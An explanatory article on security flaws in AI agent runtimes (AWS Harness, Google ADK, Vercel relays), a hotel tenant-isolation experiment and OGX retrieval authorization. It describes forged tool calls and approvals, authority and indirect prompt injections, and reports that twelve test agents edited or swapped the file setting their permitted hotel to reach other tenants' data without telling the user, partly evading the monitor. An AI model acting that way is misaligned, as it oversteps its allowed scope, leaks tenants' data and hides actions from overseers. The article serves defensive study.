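The flaw could also have exposed one customer's data to another. Suppose the accounting company's server passed messages from users' browsers to Harness without checking their structure. A bakery employee could have sent a call to the invoice search with the florist's customer number. A system prompt telling the model to search only the bakery's invoices would not have stopped the call, because no model would have read the prompt. If the database checked only the execution role, the employee would have received the florist's invoices. The server could have prevented this by accepting only plain text from the browser and building the messages itself.

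By 31 July 2026 AWS had changed the service to reject tool calls in the last message before they reach the loop. Customers did not have to do anything.

### Google: forged approvals

Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) lets a developer require confirmation for a sensitive tool. ADK then holds the model's call until a person approves it. In versions before 2.5.0, an attacker who could insert events into the agent's session history could forge the approval.

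*CVE-2026-18236 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, lists three checks that ADK did not make: whether the tool belonged to the running agent, whether the tool required confirmation, and whether the arguments in the confirmation matched the original call.

Suppose the accounting assistant can pay invoices if an employee approves, and the model asks to pay a flour mill €400. Because ADK did not compare the arguments in an approval with those in the model's request, an attacker could forge an approval that named another payee and a larger amount, without any employee approving the payment. ADK also did not check whether a tool required confirmation, so a forged approval could run tools that needed no approval, such as the invoice search. And because it did not check which agent a tool belonged to, one agent could apparently run a tool that the developer had given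 only to another.

Google rated the flaw 9.3, assuming that the attacker needs no privileges. That assumption is right for an application that lets anyone submit session events, but too pessimistic for one in which only the company's own server can write to the history.

A second flaw affected ADK's resumable mode, which lets an interrupted run continue. The mode accepted user-written events containing function calls (Google's term for tool calls) and could run the tools they named. This flaw is closer to the AWS one because the attacker supplies the call itself rather than the approval.

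Google fixed both flaws in ADK 2.5.0, released on 16 July 2026, but issued a CVE number only for the forged approvals (CVE numbers identify entries in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities). Ingber and Ivgi told The Hacker News that the other flaw did not get one because resumable mode is newer and off by default. A company that looks only for CVE numbers will miss the second flaw, although the same upgrade fixes it.

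### Vercel: a program recognised by its path

Vercel publishes packages that connect its AI SDK, a kit for building AI applications, to the coding agents Codex and OpenCode. Vercel also calls these packages harnesses, but they are unrelated to AWS's service. The coding agent works in a sandbox, and the application can offer it tools that run outside it, on the host. A relay passes requests from the sandbox to these host tools.

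The agent's requests reach the relay through a small helper program. The relay tried to recognise the helper by checking whether the command line of the process that sent the request, meaning the text used to start it, contained the path of the helper's script. But whoever starts a program decides what its command line contains, so malicious code in the sandbox could pass the check and call any of the host tools.

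NVD's *CVE-2026-64650 Detail*, on the Codex package, and *CVE-2026-64651 Detail*, on the OpenCode package, give the same three conditions for an attack. The software had to be running on Linux, it had to have an active session with at least one host tool, and untrusted code had to be running in the sandbox. The last condition is easy to meet because coding agents routinely install other people's packages and run their build scripts. The host tools at risk could include ones that look up secrets, deploy software or call cloud services.

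Both flaws have a score of 6.3. Vercel released the repaired versions on 10 July 2026, 1.0.29 for Codex and 1.0.28 for OpenCode. (Both CVE records contain errors. The Codex record names the OpenCode package in its description, and the OpenCode record contradicts itself about the fixed version. The Hacker News took the correct numbers from the advisories on GitHub.)

| Product | What the attacker needed | What the software accepted | Severity |
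| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AWS Harness | An authenticated account | A tool call in the last message | 8.6 |
| Google ADK, confirmations | A way to insert events into the session history | A forged approval | 9.3 |
| Google ADK, resumable mode | A way to submit events as a user | A function call written by the user | No separate CVE |
| Vercel's Codex and OpenCode packages | Code running in a Linux sandbox | A request from a process with the right path in its command line | 6.3 |

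### What the attacker gains

A person who is allowed to talk to an agent can ask for anything, but is not entitled to have every request carried out. The model decides which requests become tool calls, within its instructions and any filters or approvals the developer has added. The runtime then carries out the calls with its own authority over the tools. In all these cases, the attacker escalated privileges by bypassing the model's decision and using the runtime's authority directly, which makes the runtime a confused deputy.

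Model safeguards make some attacks fail, and attackers have to spend effort getting around them, so bypassing the model removes some protection. One could argue that this loss is small because nobody should rely on a model to guard anything. David C's description of models as inherently confusable supports this argument, and a company that already treated every tool call as hostile would have had little to fear from CoreBreak. The argument does not apply to Google's confirmations, where the missing safeguard was a person's approval.

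The tools attached to the agent limit the damage. AWS points out that a harness with no configured tools could not run any, and one with a restricted set could run only those. More precisely, let $A(T)$ be the set of actions that the attached tools $T$ will carry out for the runtime, and $P(c)$ the set of actions that caller $c$ may already take without the agent. The caller gains

$$A(T) \setminus P(c),$$

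the actions in the first set that are not in the second. A developer can shrink this by attaching fewer tools, or by having each backend check the user's own permissions as well as the runtime's. With a shell tool, on the other hand, $A(T)$ includes everything the execution role permits, so a list with one tool on it can still be dangerous.

The severity scores are a poor guide to which flaw is worst for a particular company, because they rest on different assumptions. The AWS score, as broken down in *CVE-2026-18830* (2026) from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, includes no effect on systems beyond the vulnerable one, even though many tools are built to act on other systems. Vercel's scores include a high impact on other systems, and are lower largely because the attacker must already have code in the sandbox. If a company's coding agent can deploy software to its live website,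 the flaw rated 6.3 may be the more serious one.

The advisories and CVE records do not indicate whether anyone used these flaws in a real attack before they were fixed. Ingber and Ivgi gave the companies working demonstrations but had not published them as of early August.

### How the repairs differ

The three companies' fixes have the same aim, but they differ in how much they establish about where a call came from. The Hacker News nevertheless describes them as converging on the same control.

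AWS's fix for Harness is the simplest, since the service refuses any tool call in the last message, whichever tool it names. But AWS could not refuse all tool data from callers, because Harness supports inline functions, tools that the caller's own program runs. Harness passes the model's call to that program and waits for the result. AWS now keeps the model's call in the session and accepts a result only if it matches a call that is still pending. This prevents a caller from inventing a call, though the caller can still return a false result.

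AWS warns that callers who can set certain model options can redirect the model request to an endpoint they choose. That endpoint could presumably return any tool call, and Harness would treat it as the model's. Checking that a call came from the model would not prevent this, because the attacker's endpoint takes the model's place. Applications should therefore not let untrusted users set these options. AWS recommends removing them from requests or allowing only approved values.

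Google's repair compares each confirmation with the call recorded in the session, and adds the other two missing checks. This ties the approval to a particular tool and its arguments. But an attacker who could write anything into the session history might forge the original call as well as the approval. ADK now rejects function calls in user messages, which blocks the most obvious way to do this. It probably doesn't stop an attacker who can alter the stored history directly and label an event as the model's.

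Vercel's repair comes closest to enforcing the condition $\phi_k \in O(i_k)$. The component that connects the SDK to the coding agent observes the model's output. When the model makes a tool call, the relay receives a single-use, short-lived authorization for that tool with exactly that input. Code in the sandbox can no longer choose another tool, change the arguments or repeat an earlier call, whatever its command line.

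A month earlier, Vercel had fixed a related problem that let a client program forge a user's approval of a tool call. Vercel credited Claude and Anthropic's security team with helping, and Ingber and Ivgi attribute the discovery to Anthropic's Mythos model. Developers can now have the server sign each approval with a secret key. The client can carry a signed approval but cannot create or alter one without the key. This suits applications where the client stores the conversation, because the server does not need its own record to check approvals against. However, the signatures are optional, so developers have to know to turn them on.

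*Agentic AI as a Cybersecurity Attack Surface* (February 2026) recommends that runtimes restrict tools by cryptographic proof of where a call came from, rather than by whether its content seems legitimate.

Proof that a model made a tool call does not show that the call is a good idea. As Wysopal recounts in *Who Authorized That Tool Call?*, the games company Roblox found during internal testing that a hidden instruction in a GitHub issue could get the coding agent Claude Code to upload credentials to a public repository. Because the model itself generated the call, a one-time authorization tied to its output would have allowed it. Companies need other limits against this kind of attack, such as network rules that block the upload.

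### Strands: whose job is it to check?

AWS's fix covers only the managed Harness service. According to Ingber and Ivgi, Harness uses Strands, AWS's open-source framework for building agents, and the Python version of Strands has a similar code path. If the latest message contains a tool call, the loop skips the model and runs the tool.

Strands Agents added the shortcut deliberately and listed it as a new feature in its release notes. It can help when a program stops after the model has requested a tool and later resumes from a saved conversation, because the model does not have to make the same decision again. In April 2026 a contributor warned that outsiders might be able to inject tool calls this way and proposed removing the shortcut. The proposal closed unmerged on 19 June, and The Hacker News found the shortcut in the current code on 5 August.

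Ingber and Ivgi say AWS told them the behaviour was the customer's responsibility, and that it changed the documentation instead of the code. Strands Agents' *Trusted Message History* now states that an agent treats its message history as trusted, and that whoever writes a tool call at the end of that history chooses the tool and its arguments "outright". Developers should build the history in their own application or load it from storage that only the application can write to.

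If an application has to accept history from users, the developer should remove tool calls from the end of it. The program has to repeat the check until the last message contains no tool call, because the message before a removed one may contain another. Even then, a forged tool result elsewhere in the history can mislead the model about what a tool returned. Rejecting user-supplied history altogether is simpler and less error-prone.

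AWS has a reasonable case for its position. Strands is a library that runs inside the developer's own program, and code there that can freely change the message history can usually call the tools itself. Only the developer knows whether a message came from a stranger or from the application's own database. An application that passes on only plain text is not exposed to this attack. AWS has also shown developers how to check incoming messages before any model or tool runs, and a check for tool calls would fit in the same place.

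Wysopal, a co-founder of the security company Veracode, points out that leaving this to developers makes vulnerable applications hard to find. Companies usually find vulnerable components by comparing installed versions with published advisories, but Strands has no advisory or repaired version. A scanner can detect that an application contains Strands, but not that it passes users' messages into the shortcut. To find that out, someone has to trace how data moves through each application.

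AWS's own experience is further evidence against its position. If Harness does use this part of Strands, AWS's engineers failed to remove tool calls from callers' messages before passing them into the loop, a mistake AWS now expects its customers to avoid. AWS gave the mistake a CVE number when it occurred in Harness. Developers outside AWS are unlikely to be more careful, particularly those who wrote their applications before the warning appeared.

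AWS has not extended the Harness repair to agents that customers run directly on AgentCore Runtime either. It tells those customers that Runtime provides "no server-side protection" against injected tool calls, and that their program must check that the user's prompt is plain text. This check is easy to overlook because a program written for text may work just as well when a caller sends structured blocks.

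A better default would be for Strands to call the model unless the developer has explicitly allowed it to resume from a stored tool call. Strands already has a narrower mechanism that restores a call the agent saved before an interruption. Applications that depend on the broader shortcut could turn it on, and other applications would be protected even if their developers hadn't read the warning.

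## When the model names the tenant: an experiment with tool signatures

Vercel's repair ensures that a tool call came from the model, with the arguments the model chose. But if one of those arguments is a customer number, the model still decides whose data the tool returns. *The Stochastic Deputy* (Baig, Gillani and colleagues, 2026) argues that no tool should have such an argument. It tests the idea on a hotel management system in which each hotel is a tenant.

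*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examined the public code of two frameworks for building agents, LangChain/LangGraph and LlamaIndex, and of a toolkit from the payments company Stripe. All three let developers limit which tools an agent has, but none checks by default whether the caller is authorized to use the values the model fills in, such as the account that receives a refund.

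### A valid check that permits too much

Baig and colleagues assume a more careful developer who checks the value. In what they call parameter-mediated authorization, the caller names a tenant, and the service returns that tenant's rows if the caller may access them. Caller $p$'s entitlement, $\mathcal{E}(p)$, is the set of tenants $p$ may access.

This works well for ordinary programs. The program's code determines which tenant it names, so an attacker has to change the code or steal a credential. With a model, a prompt injection can change the choice. The service still checks the entitlement correctly, but one successful injection can reach

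$$\text{Reachable}(p) = \bigcup_{t \in \mathcal{E}(p)} \text{Rows}(t),$$

which is every row of every tenant the caller may access.

Suppose a manager looks after 40 hotels with 500 bookings each and asks the assistant about one hotel. The task needs at most 500 bookings, but the assistant can retrieve all 20,000. For a receptionist at a single hotel, the assistant can retrieve only that hotel's 500 bookings. Most users of the system that Baig and colleagues studied have small entitlements, so this excess access mainly concerns the minority with large ones.

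The manager is allowed to see all 20,000 bookings, so retrieving them leads to a leak only if the data then reaches somebody else. This could happen if the assistant puts one owner's figures into another owner's report, or follows a planted instruction to email the data to an attacker.

### What makes a deputy stochastic

Hardy's compiler misused its authority in the same way every time a user named the billing file. A model is less predictable. Baig and colleagues call a deputy stochastic if it meets three conditions:

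- It has authority over more resources than the current request needs, and selects which to use.
- Its selection comes from a process with no guarantee of correctness, so the same input may produce different selections.
- Instructions and data reach it through the same channel, so text from an attacker competes with the user's own instructions.

If a model behaves well in a thousand trials, failures are probably rare, but without a guarantee, testing cannot rule them out. Teaching the deputy to check whose authority it is using would not work either, because the check depends on telling instructions from data, and both arrive through the same channel.

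The shared channel seems to matter more than the randomness. A model that always gave the same answer to the same input would still be open to prompt injection, and an attacker could test attacks on it until one worked.

Baig and colleagues therefore assume that the attacker controls the model completely, and ask what the rest of the system would still prevent.

### Five invariants

The design has five properties, called invariants, that are supposed to hold whatever the model does.

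| Invariant | Requirement | Failure it should prevent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interface invariance | No tool has an argument that selects a tenant | The model names another tenant |
| Context binding | The entitlement comes only from a token signed by the login service | A caller claims a false identity |
| Enforcement relocation | A layer below the tools adds the tenant filter to every query | A developer forgets the filter in a new tool |
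| Transitive closure | The filter covers every table in a query | A linked table returns another tenant's records |
| Egress minimization | One function masks personal data in all tool results | A tool returns contact details that the task does not need |

Under interface invariance, a booking search might take a status, a start date and a maximum number of results, but no hotel number. Google's database toolbox does something close to this. According to Google's *AuthServices*, the toolbox can replace the value of a tool's parameter with a field from the user's identity token. Genkit's *MCP Toolbox for Databases* shows a developer using this feature to fill in a tenant ID.

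Context binding needed care even with signed tokens. During development, the code that read hotel numbers from the token accepted digits from other scripts, such as Arabic-Indic numerals. Group names that looked different to an administrator could therefore refer to the same hotel. The code now accepts only the digits 0 to 9.

Transitive closure matters because the hotels share a register of guests. If a returning guest books at a second hotel, the booking may point to a record that the first hotel created. A query that filters only bookings by hotel would then return the first hotel's record, including the guest's name and telephone number. About two fifths of the audited links between tables crossed a tenant boundary at least once, and in the worst link, 15.72% of rows did.

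The masking function hides telephone numbers and email addresses and reduces dates of birth to the year. It leaves guests' names visible because a receptionist asking who is arriving today needs them.

Baig and colleagues argue that the invariants together keep every returned row within the caller's entitlement, but they offer no machine-checked proof. They evaluated their own production system, and three of the four authors work for Fandaqah, the company that operates it. Their code analysis found no tool that reached the database outside the approved path, and a test with one real user's entitlement returned no data outside that entitlement. These results are useful evidence, but only about one version of one system. The authors also have an interest in the design's success, although they report several findings that count against it.

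### Two places to put the filter

If every tool adds its own tenant filter, a developer who forgets one exposes other tenants' data without causing an error. The design instead puts the filter in the database engine or in a single application module that handles all queries.

Some databases have row-level security, which attaches a filter to a table. PostgreSQL's *Row Security Policies* explains that the database normally applies the filter to each row before any condition in the query. If an administrator turns on row security without writing a policy, ordinary users see no rows. Superusers always bypass the filter, and the table's owner normally does too, so the tool server should connect under an ordinary account that doesn't own the table.

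The filter also needs a source for the current tenant. On Microsoft's SQL Server, a program can store the tenant in the connection's session and mark the value read-only. According to Microsoft's *sp_set_session_context*, nobody can then change the value on that connection, but the read-only setting is off by default.

Fandaqah uses MySQL, which has no built-in row-level security. Baig and colleagues imitate it with views, which are stored queries that programs can read like tables. The tool server's account can read the views but not the tables behind them, and each view filters rows using a variable that holds the list of permitted hotels. But MySQL cannot lock that variable, so an attacker who can run commands on the connection could change it.

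The application module accepts only query objects from a builder that always adds the filter, and stops with an error if a developer passes it a query as plain text. But its database account can read every table, so the protection works only if all code accesses the database through the module.

| | Database engine | Application module |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A developer forgets the filter | The database applies it anyway | The program stops with an error |
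| Code bypasses the intended path | The database refuses access to the table | The code can read every tenant's rows |
| Changes needed in the database | Views or policies for each table | None |

Microsoft's *Implement row-level security with session context in Data API builder* describes a similar choice. Data API builder can add a filter to each query itself or pass the user's details to SQL Server for the database to enforce. Enforcement in the database is safer because a bypass fails instead of exposing everyone's data, but it requires permission to change the database, which the team building an agent may not have.

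Fandaqah's production system uses the application module. Baig and colleagues tried the views only on a local copy of the database structure, so their production tests are evidence only for the application module, the weaker of the two arrangements.

### Filtering by a list of hotels

Moving the filter into the database can make queries much slower. An index lets the database go straight to a given hotel's rows, which works easily when the filter specifies one hotel. But a manager's entitlement is a list of hotels that the views have to read from the session, which makes the index harder to use.

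The obvious ways to check whether a hotel is on the list put the hotel column inside a function, so MySQL has to scan the whole index instead of looking up individual hotels. On the largest indexed table, with a list of three hotels, this took a median of 5,781 milliseconds.

The fix is to turn the list into a small temporary table with MySQL's JSON_TABLE function and join it to the main table. The database then does one index lookup per hotel and returns the same rows. This took 101 milliseconds, and the slow version took 57 times as long. The fix requires an index on the hotel column, which about a fifth of the tables that the tools are allowed to use did not have.

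This remedy does not help the production system, because its application module writes the list directly into each query. With ten hotels, a query took about a second. Somewhere between ten and fifteen hotels, MySQL switched to a different query plan, and the time rose to ten seconds. The manager with 40 hotels would probably wait at least that long for each query. Baig and colleagues attribute the slowdown to a missing index but could not test the fix on their read-only copy of the database. The views, which are safer, were also faster with 20 hotels, taking about 1.5 seconds.

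Opening database connections also takes time. Programs often keep them open and reuse them, but a reused connection may still carry the previous user's list of hotels. The next user would then see another tenant's data, even though no query contained a mistake and nothing unusual appeared in the log. Fandaqah instead opens a new connection for every request, which took 638 milliseconds in the test, partly because the traffic went through a VPN. Baig and colleagues had earlier called this delay negligible. They now think that reusing connections and resetting the list each time would be a better design, but they have not built it.

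These timings say little about other databases, but the general problem should occur wherever an engine has to filter by a protected list.

### The experiment

To test interface invariance, Baig and colleagues gave agents a hotel task and a tool server that held the only database credentials. The simulated user could access three hotels and was working on one. The researchers counted a trial as a leak if the server's log showed that a tool had returned rows from another hotel, whatever the agent said in its answer.

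The experiment had three arms. In arm A, the booking search took a hotel number as an argument, and the server accepted any of the user's three hotels. In arm B, the search had no such argument, and the server took the hotel from the session. Arm C was the same as arm A, but with an added instruction telling the model never to retrieve another hotel's data and to ignore any request for it.

Besides harmless control requests, the agents received three kinds of request for another hotel's data:

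- A plausible pretext, in which the user said they were preparing a comparison and asked for the same figures for another hotel.
- An authority injection, which imitated a privileged system instruction.
- An indirect injection, hidden in a guest's note that the tool returned.

The 373 trials covered eight model configurations: Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.4 mini, three versions of GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and two small local models. Some agents reached the tools through a command line and others through MCP. In a separate check of 27 cases, the server made the same access decisions through both interfaces.

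| Plausible-pretext trials | Arm A: hotel argument | Arm B: no hotel argument | Arm C: hotel argument and instruction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trials | 41 | 56 | 33 |
| Agent tried to get another hotel's data | 26 | At least 24 | 0 |
| Trials with a leak | 26 | 12 | 0 |

In arm A, the server served all 26 attempts because it was designed to check only whether the user could access the hotel, and the user could access all three. The experiment measured how often agents tried, which they did in 26 of 41 trials (63%).

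The 63% compliance rate depends heavily on the mix of models. Claude complied in all 18 of its trials, and GPT-5.4 mini, Gemini and the two small models complied in all eight of their combined trials. The GPT-5.6 versions declined in all 15 of theirs. A different mix could have produced almost any rate, so 63% is not a good estimate of how agents behave in general.

In arm A, GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini each followed the authority injection in all 18 trials. Gemini also followed the indirect injection in 9 of 18 trials, while GPT-5.4 mini never did. Claude and GPT-5.6 never followed either kind. Baig and colleagues conclude that a company's failure rate could change when it switches providers or model versions, even if its own code stays the same.

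They also report no leaks in 108 trials of the two injections under arms B and C, and take this as evidence that the interface withstands such attacks. But those trials used only Claude and GPT-5.6, which had already resisted the same attacks in arm A. Testing the interface would have required trials with GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini, which are missing.

The same gap affects the result for the written instruction. GPT-5.6 had declined the pretext without an instruction, so the evidence that the instruction helps comes from Claude, which went from complying in 18 of 18 trials to 0 of 18. The effect is large, but Claude's true failure rate with the instruction could still be as high as about 18% by the study's statistical method. The result also doesn't show whether the instruction would help the models that complied most readily with the injections.

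Arms A and B differed in more than the tool's signature, which Baig and colleagues describe as the only difference. Arm A checked the request against all three hotels in the user's entitlement, while arm B limited the session to one. A server that kept the hotel argument but accepted only the hotel the user was working on would also have refused all 26 requests. A fourth arm with that check would have shown how much removing the argument contributes by itself.

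Removing the argument still has practical advantages. Developers no longer have to remember to check it, and the model cannot fill in the wrong hotel by accident. But the limit on the session provides most of the protection, as the leaks in arm B also suggest.

### Twelve agents that changed their own scope

In arm B, no tool call succeeded in naming another hotel. The 12 leaks happened because the test server read the permitted hotel from an ordinary file, and some agents could write files from a command line. Seven agents replaced the hotel in the file they were given, and five wrote a new file and pointed the server to it. None of them mentioned this in their answers to the user.

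Gemini edited the file in 11 of 13 trials and GPT-5.4 mini in 1 of 13. Claude never did, and some of its agents considered it but decided that it would circumvent the control. In further tests, Claude leaked no data in 15 runs with a command line or in 15 without one. Agents need a way to write to the file, but they don't always use it.

The researchers' monitor looked for sessions that used an unexpected file, so it found the five new files but missed the seven edited ones. Some agents also used a file from a neighbouring trial. The server's log attributed these calls to the trial that owned the file, so one Claude trial wrongly appeared to have leaked data until the researchers compared the timestamps.

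Fandaqah's production system puts the entitlement in a signed token, which an agent cannot alter without invalidating the signature. The server rejected all seven kinds of missing or invalid credentials that the researchers tried. But a signature does not stop an agent from using somebody else's valid token if it can find one, as the agents that borrowed neighbouring files did, so the tokens must be kept where the agent cannot reach them.

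### What would limit a session to one hotel

The production token is also a problem for the argument, because it contains the user's whole entitlement. The manager's token covers all 40 hotels, so an agent could reach the other 39 without forging anything.

The formal goal has the same limitation. For any sequence of tool calls $\sigma$, it requires only that

$$\text{Rows}(\sigma) \subseteq \bigcup_{t \in \mathcal{E}(p)} \text{Rows}(t).$$

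The right-hand side is the same set that Baig and colleagues earlier gave as the damage from one injection. Because the user could access all three hotels, Arm A meets this goal in every trial, including the 26 that they count as leaks. A design can therefore meet the goal and still allow the harm that motivated the goal.

The goal is good enough for the receptionist with one hotel and for the bakery's employees in the accounting example, because their entitlement and their task cover the same tenant. For the manager, a search without a hotel argument would presumably return bookings from all 40 hotels. Where a tool must work on one hotel, the design uses an earlier tool to select it, and the server checks the selection against the entitlement. If the model makes that selection, it still chooses the tenant, but one step earlier.

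Baig and colleagues acknowledge that their goal does not confine a session to its intended tenant. They describe their role checks as a separate way to address this, but those checks determine which tools a user may call, not which hotel the tools should read. The audit log does not help much either, since a query for the wrong hotel within the entitlement looks the same as a correct one.

The most direct solution is to let the user choose the hotel outside the conversation, for instance from a menu. The login service can then issue a token for that hotel only. If $t_s$ is the hotel chosen for session $s$, then an injection can reach no more than

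$$\text{Reachable}(p, s) = \text{Rows}(t_s),$$

or 500 bookings instead of 20,000. This also removes the need to filter by a list, which caused most of the trouble with speed.

AWS describes most of the necessary machinery. In AWS's *Propagate user authorization context in AI agents with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, from August 2026, the login service puts an employee's department into a signed token. AWS exchanges the token for temporary credentials that can read only that department's part of a database table. The agent's own role cannot read the table at all. AWS argues that relying on filters in the application would create a single point of failure. (It has to accept such a filter for document search in its own example. Arceo and Narsing examine that problem, which the next section covers.)

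In this example, the department comes from the employee's user profile and rarely changes. A hotel manager would need a new token whenever they switched hotels, and the old one would have to expire soon afterward.

It also matters who requests the narrower credentials. AWS notes that an agent can ask for temporary credentials with fewer permissions than its role. This helps against mistakes, but an attacker who controls the agent could request credentials for a different hotel. AWS's *Enforcing tenant isolation* has the MCP server obtain the credentials instead, using tenant information that comes with the request. This is safer as long as the model cannot change that information.

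A company that wants to keep the hotel argument can check it against the session's hotel. Mellafe Zuvic built a similar control, ScopeGate, which compares arguments with values that the operator has approved. It blocked all 48 prepared bypass attempts and all 29 unauthorized calls from a model that could see why earlier attempts had failed. In the manager's case, the approved list for each session would have to contain only that session's hotel, because a list of all 40 hotels would permit as much as before.

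There is also independent evidence that narrower permissions limit what an agent can do once it has chosen the wrong action. Hagverdiyev (2026), in *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, recorded the requests that five small models made after reading planted text, then submitted each request under both broad and task-limited credentials. Of the 2,054 requests that fell outside the models' tasks, 1,649 succeeded with broad credentials and none succeeded with task-limited ones. The task-limited credentials did not block any permitted request.

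Hagverdiyev acknowledges that the zero is unsurprising, because the server was checking against the same rules that defined a violation. Hagverdiyev also wrote the permissions for each task by hand, and a real system needs another source for them. The limits still cannot catch every misuse; for example, an agent that may pay a certain bill could pay it twice.

One possible source of permissions is the user's request. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) proposes computing permissions when someone assigns the work. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) proposes deriving them from the user's description of the task and asking the user about any call outside it. In its tests, according to Hagverdiyev, 71 of 100 tasks went through without such a question as originally worded, and all 100 did after they were reworded more precisely. All 634 hostile calls triggered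 a question.

Deriving permissions from text would not have stopped the pretext in the hotel experiment, because the user's message named the other hotel. Granting access is correct if the manager wrote that message, but if the manager pasted it from somebody else's email, the permission would come from the attacker's text. Mellafe Zuvic similarly warns against letting a model write or expand its own permissions, because the injection that corrupts the call could corrupt the permissions too.

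A menu therefore seems the better choice for a hotel system. It is slightly less convenient, because the manager has to select both hotels before asking for a comparison, but no text in the conversation can change that selection.

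## OGX: retrieval and tools authorised on one shared server

Removing the tenant from a tool's signature works when the server can look up the right rows itself. Document search is harder because an agent usually finds documents by how well they match a question, and the match score doesn't reflect who may read them.

Arceo and Narsing of Red Hat address this in OGX, an open-source server for AI applications that began at Meta as Llama Stack. Red Hat also supplies OGX to its customers (*Llama Stack to OGX migration*). According to OGX's *Architecture*, an application sends a single request, and the server runs the whole agent loop and returns the final answer. One OGX server can do this for many tenants.

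### Relevant documents and permitted documents

Before a search, the system splits documents into passages called chunks and converts each into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. It converts the question the same way and returns the chunks whose embeddings are closest to the question's. Neither this method nor keyword search takes into account who owns a chunk.

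Suppose the bakery and the florist keep their documents in one index, and a bakery employee asks what to do about a wholesale customer who pays late. The scores in this example are invented.

| Document | Owner | Relevance | Bakery may read it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Late-payment terms for wholesale customers | Florist | 0.91 | No |
| Letter to a café about an overdue bill | Bakery | 0.84 | Yes |
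| List of overdue wholesale accounts | Florist | 0.79 | No |
| Flour delivery schedule | Bakery | 0.35 | Yes |

If the search returns everything above 0.6, the employee gets two of the florist's documents without having attempted any attack. Arceo and Narsing call this the relevance-authorization gap. A secure search for user $u$ and query $q$ should return only

$$\{\, d \in D : \text{relevance}(q,d) > \theta \;\wedge\; P(u,d) = \text{permit} \,\},$$

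where $D$ is the whole collection, $\theta$ is the relevance threshold and $P$ is the access policy. Only the letter to the café meets both conditions. A better search engine would not help, since the florist's terms really are the best answer to the question.

The timing of the policy check also matters. If the system fetches only the top result and then checks permission, the employee gets nothing, even though the bakery owns a relevant letter. Some databases avoid this by applying the permission filter during the search, a technique called predicate pushdown.

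### Three layers and three checks

The design protects documents in three layers. The first is at ingestion, where OGX tags each incoming document with its tenant's attributes, and every chunk inherits the tag. The later checks rely on these tags, so if someone at the accounting company uploads the florist's contract under the bakery's account, the bakery can read it.

The next layer controls access during retrieval. OGX checks whether the user may search a particular document store, and checks the individual chunks after the search.

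In the last layer, shared inference, all tenants use the same models. Arceo and Narsing assume that a model may reveal anything in its context, so the system has to remove forbidden text before it reaches the model. If that works, a company with $N$ tenants and $M$ models can run $M$ model services instead of $N \times M$.

OGX decides who may read what by attribute-based access control (ABAC), which compares a user's attributes, such as role, team or project, with those of the resource. By default, users can access resources they own or whose attributes match theirs, and nothing else. OGX applies the rules at three points:

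- when a request arrives at the server,
- when the server looks up which component handles the requested model or document store, and
- when it reads from storage, where it adds a filter built from the user's attributes.

Having several checks helps because developers sometimes miss one. Aikido (2025) found that Llama Stack versions 0.3.0 to 0.3.3 skipped access checks on some routes to models, so users could discover or use models they were not authorised to access. Version 0.3.4 fixed this.

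Arceo and Narsing also want the agent loop to run on the server (server-side orchestration), out of reach of a malicious client. Some tools, such as those that open local files, still have to run on the client, where OGX cannot enforce its rules.

### What the experiments measured

Arceo and Narsing ran six experiments on leakage, prompt injection, latency, throughput, retrieval quality and the effect of a growing collection. For the main tests, they created three tenants (finance, engineering and legal) with 100 documents each on partly overlapping topics. They compared client-side with server-side orchestration, each with and without gating. They tested each configuration with 300 permitted queries, 300 queries for another tenant's documents and 90 injection attempts. A probe counted as a leak if it returned at least one forbidden chunk.

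| Configuration | Cross-tenant probes that leaked | Injection probes that leaked | Median response time | Queries per second, 25 at once |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Client-side, ungated | 98–100% | 72 of 90 | 3.6 s | 5.4 |
| Client-side, gated | 0% | 0 of 90 | 3.4 s | 4.2 |
| Server-side, ungated | 98–100% | 56 of 90 | 7.5 s | 2.2 |
| Server-side, gated | 0% | 0 of 90 | 6.4 s | 2.6 |

The zeros show that the gate worked as designed in a small test. They are expected, because the gate removes other tenants' chunks whatever the prompt contains.

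The injection tests covered only hostile queries, such as ones that impersonated a privileged role, and not instructions planted in a tenant's own documents. Without gating, the hostile queries leaked data less often than plain questions did, so an attacker didn't need them. A supplier's note containing planted instructions would pass the gate, because the bakery is allowed to read it, and could then lead the model to misuse the bakery's other tools. Arceo and Narsing propose passing the user's authorization along with such tool calls, but they tested only document search.

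Gating stopped the leaks as well with the loop on the client as on the server, because the test client was not compromised. Arceo and Narsing point out that a compromised client could call an ungated search. That is a good reason to move the check to the server, but a weaker reason to move the loop, because a server that refused every ungated search would keep a compromised client from other tenants' documents wherever the loop ran. Running the loop on the server matters more for tools and conversation history, which a search filter doesn't protect.

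Gating is cheap. It added about 19 milliseconds to a search, of which 14 went on contacting the login server, 5 on finding the tenant's document store and less than 1 on evaluating the policy. Server-side orchestration is more expensive, adding about three seconds per answer and roughly halving throughput under heavy load. (The server returned each answer only when complete, so users of a streaming service would see the first words sooner.)

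Arceo and Narsing report that gating does not reduce throughput and that throughput grows linearly with the number of simultaneous requests. Their figures only loosely support these claims. When the loop ran on the client, gating coincided with a drop from 5.4 to 4.2 queries per second, and raising simultaneous requests from 1 to 25 increased throughput only about elevenfold. The model was an outside service with variable response times, so small differences between configurations mean little.

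The most serious practical problem was that retrieval got worse as the collection grew. With a database that lacked predicate pushdown, OGX fetched five times as many chunks as it needed and then discarded the forbidden ones. The share of relevant chunks among the five returned fell from 100% in a collection of 100 chunks to 10% in one of 1,000 and 0.2% in one of 50,000. No data leaked, but a bakery employee might be told that no relevant letter existed. Arceo and Narsing report that databases with pushdown avoid this loss, and recommend them for production.

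In a separate test, gating raised precision (the share of returned chunks that were relevant) from 0.200 to 0.433. Giving each tenant its own index also excluded other tenants' documents, but precision stayed at 0.200. The improvement from gating therefore probably came from returning fewer chunks rather than better ones.

### Code inside the server process and outside it

Arceo and Narsing's guarantee assumes that nobody compromises the OGX server process, so it matters where tools run. OGX does its work through components called providers. Inline providers run inside the server process, while remote providers connect it to outside services.

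To do its job, the process holds keys for outside models and the password to the document database, and it handles every tenant's requests. In January 2026, Red Hat (2026) recorded a flaw in which the Llama Stack server wrote its database password to the logs in plain text. Anyone who could read the logs might then have opened the database directly, bypassing OGX's access rules.

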